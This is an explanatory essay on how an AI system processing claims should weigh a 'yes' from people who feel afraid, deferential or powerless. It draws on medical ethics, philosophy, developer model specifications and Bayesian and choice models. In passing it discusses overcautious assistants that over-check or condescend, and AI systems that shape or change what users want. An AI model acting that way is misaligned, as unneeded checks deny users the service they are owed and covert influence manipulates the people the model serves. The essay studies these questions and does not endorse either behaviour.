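# How an AI should interpret agreement from people who feel powerless toward it

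## What agreement does, and how feeling powerless weakens it

AI systems now read files, fill in forms, send messages and process claims on people's behalf, and much of this requires someone's agreement. Agreement here means any yes, spoken, written or implied, to something the system proposes or asks for. Most of the time it is straightforward, but sometimes a person says yes because she expects to lose something by refusing, assumes the system knows better, or thinks a no would change nothing. Hardly anything has been written specifically about how an AI system should interpret that kind of yes and what it may then do. The closest work comes from medical ethics and law, where a doctor, researcher or official is the one asking, and it does not always apply neatly to an AI system.

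### Evidence and permission

Agreement is evidence of what a person wants, and it can also make it permissible to do something that would otherwise wrong them. People rarely separate these two functions when they talk about consent because the two usually occur together.

A yes is evidence of what a person wants only if she would have answered differently had she wanted something else. If she would have said yes either way, whoever asked has learned nothing about her wishes.

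Agreement can also give permission, and philosophers call it valid consent when it succeeds. Healey (2018), in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*, explains what valid consent changes. If you want to practise hairdressing on someone, you start with a duty not to touch them, because people have a right to control who touches their bodies. Valid consent cancels that duty, so cutting their hair no longer wrongs them. Other duties can remain, as when a patient agrees to either of two operations and the surgeon believes that one is much better for the patient. A surgeon who performs the worse one still wrongs the patient, because she also has a duty of care, and the patient never released her from it. By the same reasoning, permission to read someone's bank records would not settle what the reader may do with them.

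The usual conditions for valid consent come from medicine: the person must have the capacity to decide, know the relevant facts, and decide voluntarily. In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) apply all three to AI assistants and understand voluntariness as the absence of control by others. Voluntariness is a matter of degree, and Nir Eyal adds in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* that the required degree varies too. Consent must be more robust for a risky or intimate intervention than for a routine blood draw, and more robust when the person asking has a conflict of interest and no supervision.

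A yes can be good evidence of what someone wants and still fall short as permission. In the Blog of the APA's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes a host who offers a guest an ornament the guest has admired. The host sincerely wants the guest to have it. She always wants others to have what they want, and she endorses this desire when she reflects on it. But she acquired the desire in a family that punished her whenever she sought anything for her own enjoyment. Pettigrew thinks that, because the punishment left her so little room to form wishes of her own, the guest still does something wrong by taking the ornament, though perhaps less wrong than if she had never offered it.

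Conversely, agreement can give valid permission without showing what a person wants. Suppose a patient with no other treatment available wants to join a clinical trial, and the researchers admit only people who let them keep leftover blood and tissue for unrelated studies. She would rather they didn't, but she signs. She would have signed either way, so her signature is no evidence that she wants the samples stored. Steel and Wendler (2022), in *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation*, argue that such permission can be valid. In their view, nobody coerces a person by attaching a condition to something she had no right to without it. The US Office for Human Research Protections disagrees about this condition, at least in trials that might benefit the participant. The disagreement is about whether the permission is valid, and neither side needs to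 assume that the patient likes the arrangement.

### One message, four sets of reasons

An AI system handles a woman's claim for housing benefit, the money that British councils pay toward a tenant's rent. It asks her for permission to read her bank records, and she replies, "ok, whatever you need".

The request is realistic. Dale's *Using AI automation to deliver rapid crisis support at scale* describes how Norfolk County Council used AI in 2025 to extract limited factual data from the bank statements of people applying for hardship support. Staff kept responsibility for the decisions, and four of them handled 1,664 applications in one peak week.

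The woman might have written her message for any of these reasons:

- She is afraid. She would prefer to keep her bank records private, but she thinks that refusing will sink the claim, or delay it until after the rent is due.
- She defers. She has not asked herself whether the records are relevant, because she assumes the system knows what a claim requires.
- She thinks refusing is futile. The council will get into her account whatever she answers, so she may as well be polite about it.
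- She is willing. She doesn't mind anyone at the council seeing the records, she wants the claim settled, and she would have refused a request that bothered her.

Fear here means expecting that refusing will lead to a penalty or the loss of something needed. A person can expect this without being threatened. Rushmoor Borough Council's *How to claim housing benefit, council tax support or universal credit* tells claimants that the more evidence they give, the quicker the decision will be. This is useful and presumably true, but a claimant who is behind on her rent can also infer that refusing to give evidence would delay the decision.

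Deference, putting the AI's judgment in place of one's own, is harder to assess. In *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, Kiener (2021) describes Betty, who has early-stage cervical cancer and refuses surgery, partly because racial prejudice keeps her from trusting her black doctor. The doctor sends in a nurse from a group whose members Betty regards as almost infallible, and he tells her only to take the medical evidence seriously. In one version, Betty thinks he is requiring her to have the operation and consents without deliberating. Kiener allows that this consent may be invalid even though the evidence favours surgery. In the other version, the nurse's remark prompts her to consider the evidence properly and make up her own mind, and her consent is valid. The nurse exploited the same prejudice both times, but Betty used her own judgment only in the second version.

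Not everyone who relies on an expert consents badly. Eyal notes that many patients would rather have physicians make certain decisions for them, and that this often seems acceptable. A claimant who says "whatever you need" may have decided to leave the choice of documents to those who know which ones they need, or may never have noticed that there was anything to decide.

Futility is the belief that a refusal would not be honoured or would change nothing. Unlike someone who is afraid, a person who feels this way expects no punishment, so a promise not to punish her would not address her belief. For example, *When Treatment Pressures Become Coercive* (Hempeler et al., 2024) cites a study of 100 people recently admitted to psychiatric hospital in South London. Two-thirds of those who had entered voluntarily were uncertain whether they were free to leave.

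Gordon (2020), in *Vulnerability in Research*, observes that research subjects may defer to an authority because they fear retribution or because they genuinely want to please someone they respect. A person can have both motives at once, and the two look much the same from outside.

### Why a mistaken feeling still counts

Even if the frightened claimant is wrong, and the system would have processed her claim just as quickly without the bank records, her agreement is no better as evidence that she didn't mind. Given what she believed, she would have said yes whether or not she minded.

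Scholars disagree about whether her mistake also invalidates the permission. On the account that the philosopher Alan Wertheimer made standard, coercion requires a threat to leave someone worse off than she has a right to be, and here nobody made a threat. Hempeler and colleagues think this account misses something, and they illustrate it with a borrowed example. A notorious mobster offers a grocer a low price for a basket of apples. He intends no harm, but the grocer knows his reputation and sells. Most people would feel that the grocer had no real choice.

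Their own case is closer to the housing claim. Mika is on a psychiatric ward and hopes for a place in assisted living, which depends on a report her psychiatrist will write. She is tired and wants to skip group therapy. The psychiatrist tells her that he would be very disappointed, and she goes because she is worried about the report. He never meant to hold a missed session against her. If a peer support worker with no part in the report had used the same words, she might still have gone, but only to avoid disappointing the worker, and that would not be coercion.

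From cases like this they derive a definition. One person coerces another into doing something if and only if four conditions hold. The first person must propose it. The second must believe that, if she refuses, he will leave her worse off than he morally ought to. The circumstances must justify that belief, and it must be understandable, given that belief, that she sees no reasonable alternative. The definition does not mention the proposer's intentions. Because the belief must be justified, a patient with the delusion that his psychiatrist will signal to attackers if he leaves is not, on this view, coerced into staying, however frightened he is.

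A groundless fear ruins a yes as evidence just as thoroughly as a reasonable fear does, but only a reasonable fear amounts to coercion. Common practice in medicine may be stricter. According to Eyal, people often regard consent as involuntary even when the researcher did nothing specific to prompt the fear, because the imbalance of power keeps the fear reasonable.

Hempeler and colleagues wrote their definition for mental healthcare, though they expect it to extend to other settings with a similar imbalance. It doesn't clearly settle the housing claim. If the council legitimately needs proof of income, it might not wrong the claimant by deciding more slowly when she withholds it. But if the rules entitle her to the benefit without giving access to her bank records, the demand looks more like a case that Steel and Wendler do consider coercive, in which a charity that serves government-funded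 dinners refuses to feed an eligible guest unless he brings a bottle of wine. Which case applies depends on the benefit rules, about which the system probably has more information than she does.

People who ask for agreement are also poor judges of the pressure they exert. Hempeler and colleagues cite two studies in which nurses said they had merely used persuasion in more than half of the cases that patients reported as informal coercion. The review *Clinical Relevance of Informal Coercion in Psychiatric Treatment* likewise warns that the coercion patients perceive does not necessarily correlate with actual coercion. In *Voluntary in quotation marks*, Potthoff, Gather and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 people in Germany who had used mental health services. The pressure these people felt depended heavily on the relationship, the building and what went unsaid.

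People's beliefs about what will happen if they refuse seem to matter in particular. The scoping review *Factors Associated with Perceived Coercion in Adults Receiving Psychiatric Care* reports a link between feeling coerced and believing that refusal would bring involuntary admission or the police. Many of the studies it covers also found a link between feeling coerced and actual threats, but some found none. All this evidence concerns human staff, some of whom can keep patients from leaving, so it is only a reason to expect that an AI system could exert pressure that nobody designed.

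### The power an AI system can hold

Vulnerability can come from a person's situation as well as from the type of person they are. Gordon gives the example of an affluent chief executive, whom nobody would ordinarily call vulnerable, arriving in an emergency department with chest pain. Her vulnerability depends on the power the other party has over her in that situation, and an AI system can have several kinds of such power.

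The most obvious reason people may feel powerless toward an AI system is that it can decide who gets a benefit, a job or a service, or influence the person who decides. Hempeler and colleagues describe mental health professionals as gatekeepers to housing, work and social benefits, and software that processes claims can be a gatekeeper too. It may look like one even when it only extracts figures from a statement for an official to read, because the claimant sees the request but not how the work is divided between the software and the official.

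The system may also know more than the claimant. It can have the benefit rules to hand, along with a record of what happened to other people who withheld a document, while she may be making a claim for the first time. This gap in knowledge makes it sensible for her to defer to the system, but also makes it hard for her to tell when she shouldn't.

A more powerful party may also be able to predict and shape what a person will say. In *Consent across power differentials*, Kumar compares this to babysitting a child when you know from experience what they will say they want in each setting you might put them in. You could then manipulate any sign of their wishes, even inadvertently. An AI system that chooses the wording and timing of a request has some of this power, whether or not anyone intends to use it.

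Finally, a system may act for an institution on which the person depends. The claimant's refusal would go to the council, and she cannot take her claim to a different council because she dislikes the software. She may not have chosen to deal with software at all. *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2025) gives the example of a client who contacts a helpdesk that covertly uses a chatbot. Dependence can also grow without an institution. Manzini and colleagues expect people to rely on assistants for essential daily tasks across many parts of life.

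Power over one part of a person's life can influence choices it should not affect. A commenter on Kumar's post makes this point about bosses who have relationships with their employees, where the prospect of promotion can influence a choice that should have nothing to do with work. Something similar could happen if the system handling the woman's housing claim also asked her to share her records to help improve the service. Her answer would not affect the claim, but she might well reply as though it did.

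### Five positions

There are at least five defensible views of what the system should do with "ok, whatever you need":

- It should take the yes at its word, because a competent adult has answered a clear question and second-guessing her is disrespectful.
- It should treat the yes as evidence and discount it, giving it less weight the more likely it is that she would have said it regardless.
- It should respect protections that agreement cannot waive, so that there are limits on what it does with a dependent person's records whatever she writes.
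- It should make refusal easy before asking, so that a yes, when it comes, is more likely to mean something.
- It should go by what she would endorse on reflection, if she understood the request and had nothing to fear from refusing it.

Much of their disagreement is factual. If almost everyone who sends that message is willing, a system that doubts it will mostly be doubting people who do want what they agreed to. Another open question is whether people feel this kind of pressure from an AI at all. And because the message is identical in all four versions of the story, a system that discounts agreement needs some other sign of which claimant sent it. A fixed limit on what the system may read would work without one.

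The remaining question is who should bear the errors. Stopping to check makes a willing claimant wait for her rent money, but if the system goes ahead without checking, it also reads the bank records of a claimant who agreed out of fear. If she was too frightened to refuse, she may also be too frightened to complain.

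## The case for taking a yes at its word

When a claimant writes "ok, whatever you need", the simplest thing the system can do is read her bank records. People who defend this think that an adult has the authority to decide who sees her bank statements, and that the claimant has used it, whether or not she is happy about it. They also think that a system which asks whether she really meant it treats her as less than competent. A mortgage applicant who sent her bank the same message would expect the bank to go ahead. If software doubts only the people who need housing benefit, it gives them less say over their own affairs because they are poor.

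Defenders can add that a choice made out of hardship is still a choice. Someone who takes a job because the rent is due has agreed to take it, and an employer who disregarded her acceptance for that reason would not be helping her. If need invalidated agreement, people with little money could hardly agree to anything.

### Mill's argument and Feinberg's exception

The classic defence of leaving adults to run their own lives is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others, never solely for her own good. One of his reasons was that an ordinary person knows far more about her own circumstances than anyone else does, and cares more about how her life turns out, whereas people who interfere for her benefit rely on generalisations that may be false or may not fit her case. He also thought that people learn to judge well by making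 choices, so someone whose neighbours keep deciding for her gets little practice.

Mill was writing about compulsion, which is much stronger than a question from software, but his point about knowledge still applies to AI. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a post about the document that sets out how its models should behave, notes that an assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation. The system handling the housing claim has only a form and a four-word message, so it can't tell whether the claimant sent the same statements to a letting agent last week without hesitation, or whether they show payments she would hate a stranger to see.

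Mill allowed exceptions. Suppose a man starts across a bridge that an official knows to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. The official may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the danger is only a possibility, the official should warn him and let him decide, unless he is, for example, a child or delirious.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this into a general distinction in *Harm to Self* (1986). Hard paternalists would protect competent adults from the consequences of even their fully voluntary choices. Soft paternalists would step in only when a choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or temporarily, to find out whether it is voluntary. Feinberg rejected hard paternalism and accepted soft paternalism, though he doubted that it was really paternalism. He also thought that choices with more dangerous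 and irreversible consequences need to be more voluntary.

Feinberg thought that pressure and mistaken beliefs could make a choice less than voluntary, and a claimant who wrongly thinks that refusing will sink her claim is subject to both. Someone who follows Feinberg therefore can't defend reading her records just because an adult said yes. They also have to hold that the yes was voluntary enough. They differ from people who would discount her agreement mainly in presuming that a yes is voluntary until something specific suggests otherwise. One could avoid the voluntariness requirement by rejecting soft paternalism too, but then it would be wrong to stop the man on the bridge.

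### Choosing to defer

People often defer to others instead of judging a matter themselves, and they are usually right to, so deference is not an obvious reason to doubt their agreement. A driver who hears a grinding noise tells the mechanic to do whatever the car needs. She has no opinion about wheel bearings and doesn't want one, but she has decided whom to trust and with what. A mechanic who insisted that she first form her own view of the bearings would waste her time.

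Joseph Raz's account of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) helps explain why this is reasonable. Raz argued that the normal way to justify authority over a person is to show that she will better follow the reasons that already apply to her if she accepts the authority's directives than if she decides for herself. The claimant has good reason to submit the right evidence but little idea what it is. If the system correctly applies the benefit rules and asks only for what they require, she does well to follow it. The same goes for patients who leave certain decisions to their physicians.

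So deference alone does not make a yes suspect. But this argument covers only people who have chosen to defer. The driver picked the garage, and she can ask for a quote, drive away if she dislikes it, and complain if the noise comes back. The claimant did not pick the software and has no other council to go to. She may still have sensibly decided to leave the documents to the system, but she would have had less to prompt her to think about it. How many AI users defer as the driver does, and how many simply submit, is a factual question.

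### What developers ask of their models

Two of the leading AI companies have published long documents on how their models should treat users' decisions, and both lean toward taking people at their word. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, says Claude should respect a user's right to decide things within her own life and purview. If she wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it her way. If she plans a legal but very dangerous activity, Claude can likewise voice concern but should respect her decision. The document also warns Claude against making too many assumptions about what a user "really" wants. Its list of an overcautious assistant's faults includes condescension about people's ability to make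 informed decisions and checking in more than a simple task requires.

Askell and colleagues also want Claude to pay attention to the user's wellbeing, including her long-term flourishing. In their example, a user says her boss will fire her unless she fixes some code, and Claude might notice her stress and consider whether to address it. When weighing a possible harm, Claude should consider whether the person consented and how vulnerable the people involved are. Askell and colleagues let Claude judge how to balance these considerations, so a model could follow their guidance whether it read the claimant's records at once or stopped to check.

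OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also emphasises users' autonomy, which OpenAI wants to maximise. It compares the assistant to a conscientious employee who may politely push back but respects the user's final decisions. OpenAI is more specific than Anthropic about agreement to actions. Before an assistant takes on a complex task, it and the user should share a clear understanding of what it may do, what data it may use and when it must stop to ask. The assistant must then stay within those limits, even if exceeding them seems to be in the user's interest.

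OpenAI also allows soft paternalism. In one example, a user who feels incredible after two nights without sleep asks for the cheapest flights to Iceland the next day, to "connect the final dots". OpenAI wants the assistant to acknowledge the user's energy, point out the lack of sleep, and encourage the user to rest and talk to someone, instead of listing flights. The request is clear, but the user's signs of mania are the reason not to simply carry it out.

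Neither company's guidance on respecting users' decisions discusses people who agree because they fear the consequences of refusing or think refusing is pointless. Askell and colleagues forbid Claude to use threats or false urgency to manipulate users against their own interests, but the housing claimant can be afraid even if no one has threatened her. OpenAI comes closest when it warns that repeatedly asking people to confirm trivial actions could teach them to confirm everything automatically. A yes given out of habit is unreliable because the person would have given it whether or not she wanted the thing. The warning also gives a practical reason to take people at their word more often, since repeated checking may make their later answers less informative.

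The gap may exist partly because both companies mostly discuss things that users ask for. The system suggested reading the claimant's bank records, and she went along with it. Askell and colleagues hold Claude to a higher standard for things it does on its own judgment than for things a person has explicitly requested, and her case falls between the two.

Later revisions don't seem to have filled the gap. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two newer versions of the *Model Spec*. The December 2025 revision added principles for users aged 13 to 17, and the August 2026 revision covered relationships with teenagers, false premises and the assistant's own limits, among other topics. Nothing in either description concerns fear or futility, although the guidance on false premises might help a claimant who said outright that she thought refusing would end her claim. The web version of Anthropic's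 *Claude's Constitution* has nearly the same preface as the January text.

### Applying the view to the housing claim

A system that takes a yes at its word serves the willing claimant best, because she gets her decision soonest and nobody questions her. It also serves a claimant who has decided to leave the choice of documents to the system.

How the system should treat a frightened claimant's yes depends on whether her fear is correct. If withholding the records would delay the decision past the day her rent is due, she is much like the person who takes a job to pay the rent. She wants to keep the records private, but she wants to keep her home more, and the trade is hers to make. If the claim would go through just as quickly without the records, she is more like the man on the bridge. She is about to give up something she values because of a false belief that the system has the information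 to correct. Mill thought the man should at least be warned, so a defender who relies on Mill should want the system to tell her the truth before it reads anything.

The same applies to a claimant who wrongly thinks that refusing would change nothing. If a claimant is right about this, because the council can lawfully get her records whatever she answers, then the system's permission to read them does not come from her yes. The council should tell her that it is going to look at them, and not present this as her decision.

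Taking her at her word also means keeping to what she agreed to, which was whatever the system *needs*. If the claim depends on her income over the past few months, the system does not need five years of transactions, and she has not offered them. OpenAI reaches a similar result for a different reason, because it wants the agreed limits on a task to keep the assistant's access to a minimum.

Askell and colleagues suggest an exercise for requests that might be dangerous, and it also applies here. Claude should imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them, because in practice it is setting a policy. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 claimants who write "ok, whatever you need" are willing, and the other 100 wrongly believe that they can't refuse. Interrogating everyone would be insulting and slow, but one sentence explaining that the records are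 optional would take the 900 only a few seconds to read. With numbers like these, the sentence seems clearly worth including, and the system doesn't have to guess which claimants are willing.

### Whether there was a choice to respect

The main objection is that respecting a choice presupposes that someone made one. This is a problem for Mill's argument from knowledge. The claimant knows better than the council whether she minds, but if she would have agreed either way, the council cannot learn this from her yes. A system that acts on her yes is then acting on her guess about what the council wants to hear.

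In *Safeguarding Vulnerable Autonomy?*, Lewis (2021) makes a related criticism of English medical law. Courts have assumed that a patient decides autonomously if a doctor gives her the medically relevant information and lets her choose. But that procedure doesn't ensure that she understood the information or thought about it. Similarly, someone who replies "ok" to a clear explanation of why the council wants bank records may not have understood the explanation or thought about it.

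The charge of paternalism is also weaker than it looks. Mill and Feinberg were largely concerned with people who want to do something risky themselves. Here the system would be going through her records, and it would wrong her if her consent were not valid. A surgeon who makes sure that a patient really agreed to an operation is checking that he is allowed to operate, not claiming to know what is good for her.

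Defenders of taking people at their word reply that an asker who is allowed to question a yes gains power over the person who gave it. English law offers some evidence for this. The High Court can use its inherent jurisdiction, which does not depend on a statute, to intervene in the lives of adults who have the mental capacity to decide but are at risk of coercion or undue influence. Lewis distinguishes two kinds of intervention. Sometimes the court tries to free the person from pressure so that she can get outside help and make up her own mind. In other cases it has someone else decide in her best interests.

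Lewis objects that once an English court regards an adult as vulnerable, it judges her reasoning by values it takes to be generally acceptable, rather than by her own values, as it would for other adults. The court can therefore take a decision away from her even if, despite the pressure she was under, she reasoned well from what she cares about. It can also act before she faces a particular decision, to prevent circumstances in which she might be unable to choose freely.

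A court at least hears evidence, and its ruling can be overturned on appeal. An AI system with the same discretion would apply it to thousands of people, most of whom would never learn that it had doubted them. OpenAI gives a similar reason for having its models follow a ranked set of instructions. The company says that if it trained them to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be adjudicating morality on a very broad scale. Deciding which users mean what they say would be a considerable power too. The housing system also works for the council, and if it may decide that a yes isn't real, it could come to dismiss an inconvenient no in the same way.

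This reply is convincing against a system that replaces the claimant's decision with its own, but much less so against one that tells her the records are optional, if they are, and asks whether she still wants to share them, because she still decides. Feinberg's soft paternalism allows about that much intervention. The second question still carries a risk, since a frightened claimant may take it as a sign that her first answer was wrong.

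## The case for treating a yes as evidence and discounting it

A second question can put pressure on a frightened claimant, so the system could discount the yes it already has instead of asking again. A doctor likewise learns little from a test that comes back positive for almost everybody, sick or well, and she can say so without accusing the patient of anything.

People who favour discounting can also use this to answer the charge of disrespect. They discount a yes according to the circumstances in which the system asked for it, which does not require them to doubt anyone's competence. They would discount a mortgage applicant's yes to her bank in the same way if she thought that refusing would lose her the loan.

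Call a claimant willing if she would choose to share her bank records when refusing cost her nothing. On this view, a yes should make the system more confident that she is willing only to the extent that willing people say yes more often than unwilling people do. Bayes' theorem makes this exact:

odds that she is willing after a yes = odds before × (share of willing people who say yes ÷ share of unwilling people who say yes)

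### Two hundred claimants

Suppose 200 people claim housing benefit and half of them are willing. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how much circumstances can matter.

| | Asked freely | Asked under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Willing claimants who say yes | 95 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Unwilling claimants who say yes | 10 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Chance that someone who says yes is willing | 90% | 52% |
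| Chance that someone who says no is willing | 5% | 9% |

When people feel free to refuse, 105 say yes and 95 of them are willing. Under pressure, 189 say yes, but only 99 of them, or about 52%, are willing. The system already put the chance that a person was willing at 50% before asking, so a yes given under pressure adds almost no evidence.

A discounted yes should leave the system's estimate of whether a person is willing about where it was before it asked, rather than count as a no. If 90% of claimants are willing, as in the earlier example of 1,000 people sending the same message, a pressured yes raises the chance that a particular claimant is willing from 90% to just under 91%. The system can then be fairly confident, but its confidence comes from what it already knew about claimants.

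A no remains informative under pressure, because 10 of the 11 people who refuse are unwilling. This partly answers the worry that a system allowed to doubt a yes would soon dismiss an inconvenient no, since its good reason for doubting a yes here hardly applies to a no.

### Choices, penalties and rewards

Researchers who want machines to learn people's preferences usually assume that people tend to choose what they value more. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula of this kind covers many types of behaviour, from comparing two options to switching off a robot. In this formula, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its value), where β measures how closely choices follow values. When β is 0 people choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option. With only two options, the log-odds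 (the natural logarithm of the odds) of choosing the first equal β times the difference in value. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and log-odds of 3 mean about 95%.

Economists use the same formula but often understand the randomness differently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that they typically assume a person always chooses her best option, and that her choices look random only because the observer can't see all her reasons. This seems closer to the housing claim, because the frightened claimant isn't being erratic when she agrees.

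To apply the formula, an observer must know which options the person thought she had. Jeon and colleagues warn that when nobody has listed the options, the observer may get them wrong and draw worse conclusions about what she values. The housing system might record a choice between sharing bank records and keeping them private, when the claimant believed that refusing meant losing her claim.

In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran set out to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone, including the people who lead them. In September 1977, for example, a CIA study described the Shah of Iran's position as very secure, and he fell 16 months later. Kuran's explanation is preference falsification, in which people publicly express a preference that differs from their private one, meaning the position they would take in a secret ballot.

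Kuran assumes that people choose a public position by weighing the rewards and punishments others attach to it and the discomfort of misrepresenting themselves. He leaves out how much they would like the political outcome, because each person knows her own voice is too small to affect it. Someone who hates the government may therefore support it in public while the opposition looks weak. As the opposition appears to grow, joining it becomes more rewarding, so a minor event can change what many people say without changing what any of them wants.

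Something similar could happen to the council. Under pressure, 189 of the 200 claimants agree, and an official who sees that figure might conclude that hardly anyone minds. If word spread that refusing was safe, the number who agree could fall to 105, even though nobody had changed her mind about her bank records.

In his review of Kuran's later book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*, Rasmusen (1996) gives a simple example. On a scale from 0 to 100, a person prefers an outcome of 30, but others would treat her best if she declared 70. She may say 30, 70 or something in between, depending on how much she cares about her reputation, expressing herself and influencing the result. Rasmusen objects that Kuran does not fully account for people who conform because they trust someone else's judgment, like diners in a Korean restaurant who let one of the party choose the dishes. This is a serious omission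 when applying Kuran's account to an AI system that people assume knows the rules.

### A model of a pressured yes

The following model puts fear, deference and futility into the noisy-choice formula. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from data.

Let u be what it is worth to the claimant for the system to read her records. It is negative if she would rather keep them private. Let a be the value that the system seems to place on reading them, and let w, between 0 and 1, be her deference, the weight she gives to the system's apparent view in place of her own. She then acts as though the reading were worth

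v = (1 − w)u + w·a

If she says yes, she gets v. If she says no, the council may honour her refusal, which leaves her with 0, or it may read the records anyway, which leaves her with v after all. Let q be the chance, in her opinion, that the council would honour a no, and let c be what she expects to lose by refusing. A no is then worth (1 − q)v − c to her. Subtracting this from v shows that a yes is better for her by qv + c, so

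log-odds of yes = β(qv + c)

In full, this is β[q(1 − w)u + qwa + c]. Only the first term inside the brackets depends on her own wishes (u), and it shrinks if she thinks refusing is futile (a low q) or defers to the system (a high w).

Fear acts through c, which adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds of saying yes. If c is large enough, nearly everybody says yes, whatever they think about their bank records. The few who refuse are then especially likely to be unwilling, since they refused despite expecting a penalty.

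If q is 0, u drops out and only c remains, so even a small c will decide the claimant's answer. A claimant this resigned might say yes just to be polite. The model probably exaggerates this effect. Kuran thinks people dislike misrepresenting themselves even when they can't affect the outcome, so some unwilling claimants would refuse on principle.

When w is close to 1, claimants act on a, and they will usually suppose that the system favours a yes because it is the one asking. If it seemed to favour a no, they would refuse, and the refusal would be just as uninformative. There is some evidence that this kind of deference varies with people's attitudes toward AI. In a study reported in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI had suggested. Those with more favourable attitudes toward AI left more of its mistakes uncorrected. Those with less favourable attitudes changed more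 labels, including some that were right, but were more accurate overall. The task had correct answers, so the study is only indirect evidence about people deciding who may see their bank records.

The model can also reproduce the table with β at 1, w at 0, and the reading worth 2.94 to willing claimants and −2.20 to unwilling ones. When q is 1 and c is 0, 95% of the willing and 10% of the unwilling say yes. When q is 0.47 and c is 3.2, those figures rise to 99% and 90%. In the second case, claimants think the council would honour a refusal slightly less than half the time, and they expect the harm from refusing to be a little greater than the reading's value to a willing claimant.

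Fear makes a yes weaker evidence and a no stronger evidence, while futility weakens both. With fear alone, a c of 4.4 makes 90% of unwilling claimants agree, and fewer than 1% of those who refuse are willing. With futility alone (q at 0.47 and no cost of refusing), 75% of claimants who say yes are willing, as are 21% of those who say no. Because the table combines the two causes, a no there is slightly less informative under pressure than when the system asks freely.

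Gradwohl, Hillman and Spruk (2026), in *Moral Inversion*, find the same pattern for rewards. In their model, people say in turn which of two accounts of a harm is correct, and everyone knows that endorsing one brings a reward. The reward makes people more likely to endorse that account, but their endorsement is weaker evidence for it, and an endorsement of the other account is stronger evidence. If the reward is worth half as much as being right, people will endorse the rewarded account unless they are at least 75% sure that it is false.

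Observers in this model know about the reward and correctly discount the endorsements, yet everyone can still end up endorsing the wrong account. Similarly, discounting can keep the housing system from being overconfident, but it can't recover what claimants would have said if they had felt free to refuse.

The model also treats u as fixed. A claimant who has dealt with the system for years might no longer mind its requests, and the model would count her as willing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining alignment when an AI can change what people want, and finds that each either may permit undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

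### How sure the system should be

Whether 52% is good enough depends on what the system is about to do. Let B be the benefit of doing something the claimant wants, and H the harm of doing it if she doesn't. If p is the probability that she is willing, then acting brings an average benefit of pB and an average harm of (1 − p)H. The benefit is larger when

p > H/(B + H)

Doctors have long used this reasoning. *The threshold model revisited* describes the version that Pauker and Kassirer developed for deciding when to treat a patient who may have a disease. *How do physicians decide to treat* gives the example of a sore throat. A doctor can prescribe an antibiotic without being certain that the patient has a streptococcal infection, as long as the infection is likely enough that the expected benefit outweighs the possible harm. Designers of software assistants have used similar reasoning. In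 a lecture on when such systems should act, Mutlu cites Eric Horvitz's 1999 principle of weighing an action's expected benefits against its expected drawbacks, which Horvitz tested in an email assistant that decided when to offer help with scheduling meetings.

Suppose the system could copy the claimant's address from an old form. This would save her some typing if she were willing and mildly annoy her if she weren't, so let B be 4 and H be 1. The threshold is 20%, and even a pressured yes is easily enough. Now suppose the system could pass five years of her bank transactions to another department. This would help her slightly if she were willing and do serious harm that is hard to undo if she weren't, so let B be 1 and H be 9. The threshold is now 90%. A pressured yes falls far short of that, and a yes from someone who felt free to refuse only just reaches it, at 90.5%.

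If the system acted on all 189 pressured yeses, copying the addresses would produce a net benefit of 306 units (99 × 4 − 90 × 1), and passing on the transactions would produce a net loss of 711 (99 × 1 − 90 × 9). Holding back the transactions avoids that loss, but 99 willing claimants then don't get what they agreed to. Their wrongly doubted yeses are more than half of those the system declines to act on. The threshold is set high enough to allow this because, with these numbers, one violation is as bad as nine missed benefits. If being doubted is itself an injury, including it in the calculation would lower the threshold.

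H also has to reflect any real penalty for refusing. A penalty that the person only fears can affect her answer, but it doesn't change H. If a claimant would otherwise miss her rent, acting on her yes might do less harm than doing nothing. If so, H is negative and the system should go ahead even if it is sure that she is reluctant.

On its own, the rule also permits too much. At a threshold of 20%, the system could copy the address without asking, since half of all claimants are willing. If B were 19 and H were 1, the threshold would be 5%, and the system could go ahead even after a pressured no, because 9% of the people who refuse are willing. Hardly anyone who favours discounting would accept that. They need a separate principle that the system must have a yes before it acts and must accept a no, however likely it is that the person is willing. The calculation can then show when a yes is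 too weak to rely on.

### Whether answers can separate wishes from pressure

All of this requires the system to know how much pressure the claimant is under, and it may be unable to learn that from her behaviour. In the model, a claimant who says yes 90% of the time may value the reading at 2.2 and expect no penalty for refusing, or value it at −2.2 and expect a penalty of 4.4. Her log-odds of saying yes are 2.2 in both cases, so the system can't tell them apart, however many times she answers the same question.

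Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved more generally that any behaviour is compatible with any set of wishes, given a suitable planner. A planner is whatever turns a person's wishes into actions, including her biases and mistakes. A woman who always agrees may want to agree and be good at getting what she wants. She may also want to refuse but always act against her wishes, or have no wishes and agree out of habit.

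Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the stranger ones, which are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour. A sensible account of someone's wishes and biases is probably more complicated. More observation doesn't help either, since they already assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. The observer has to add what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour.

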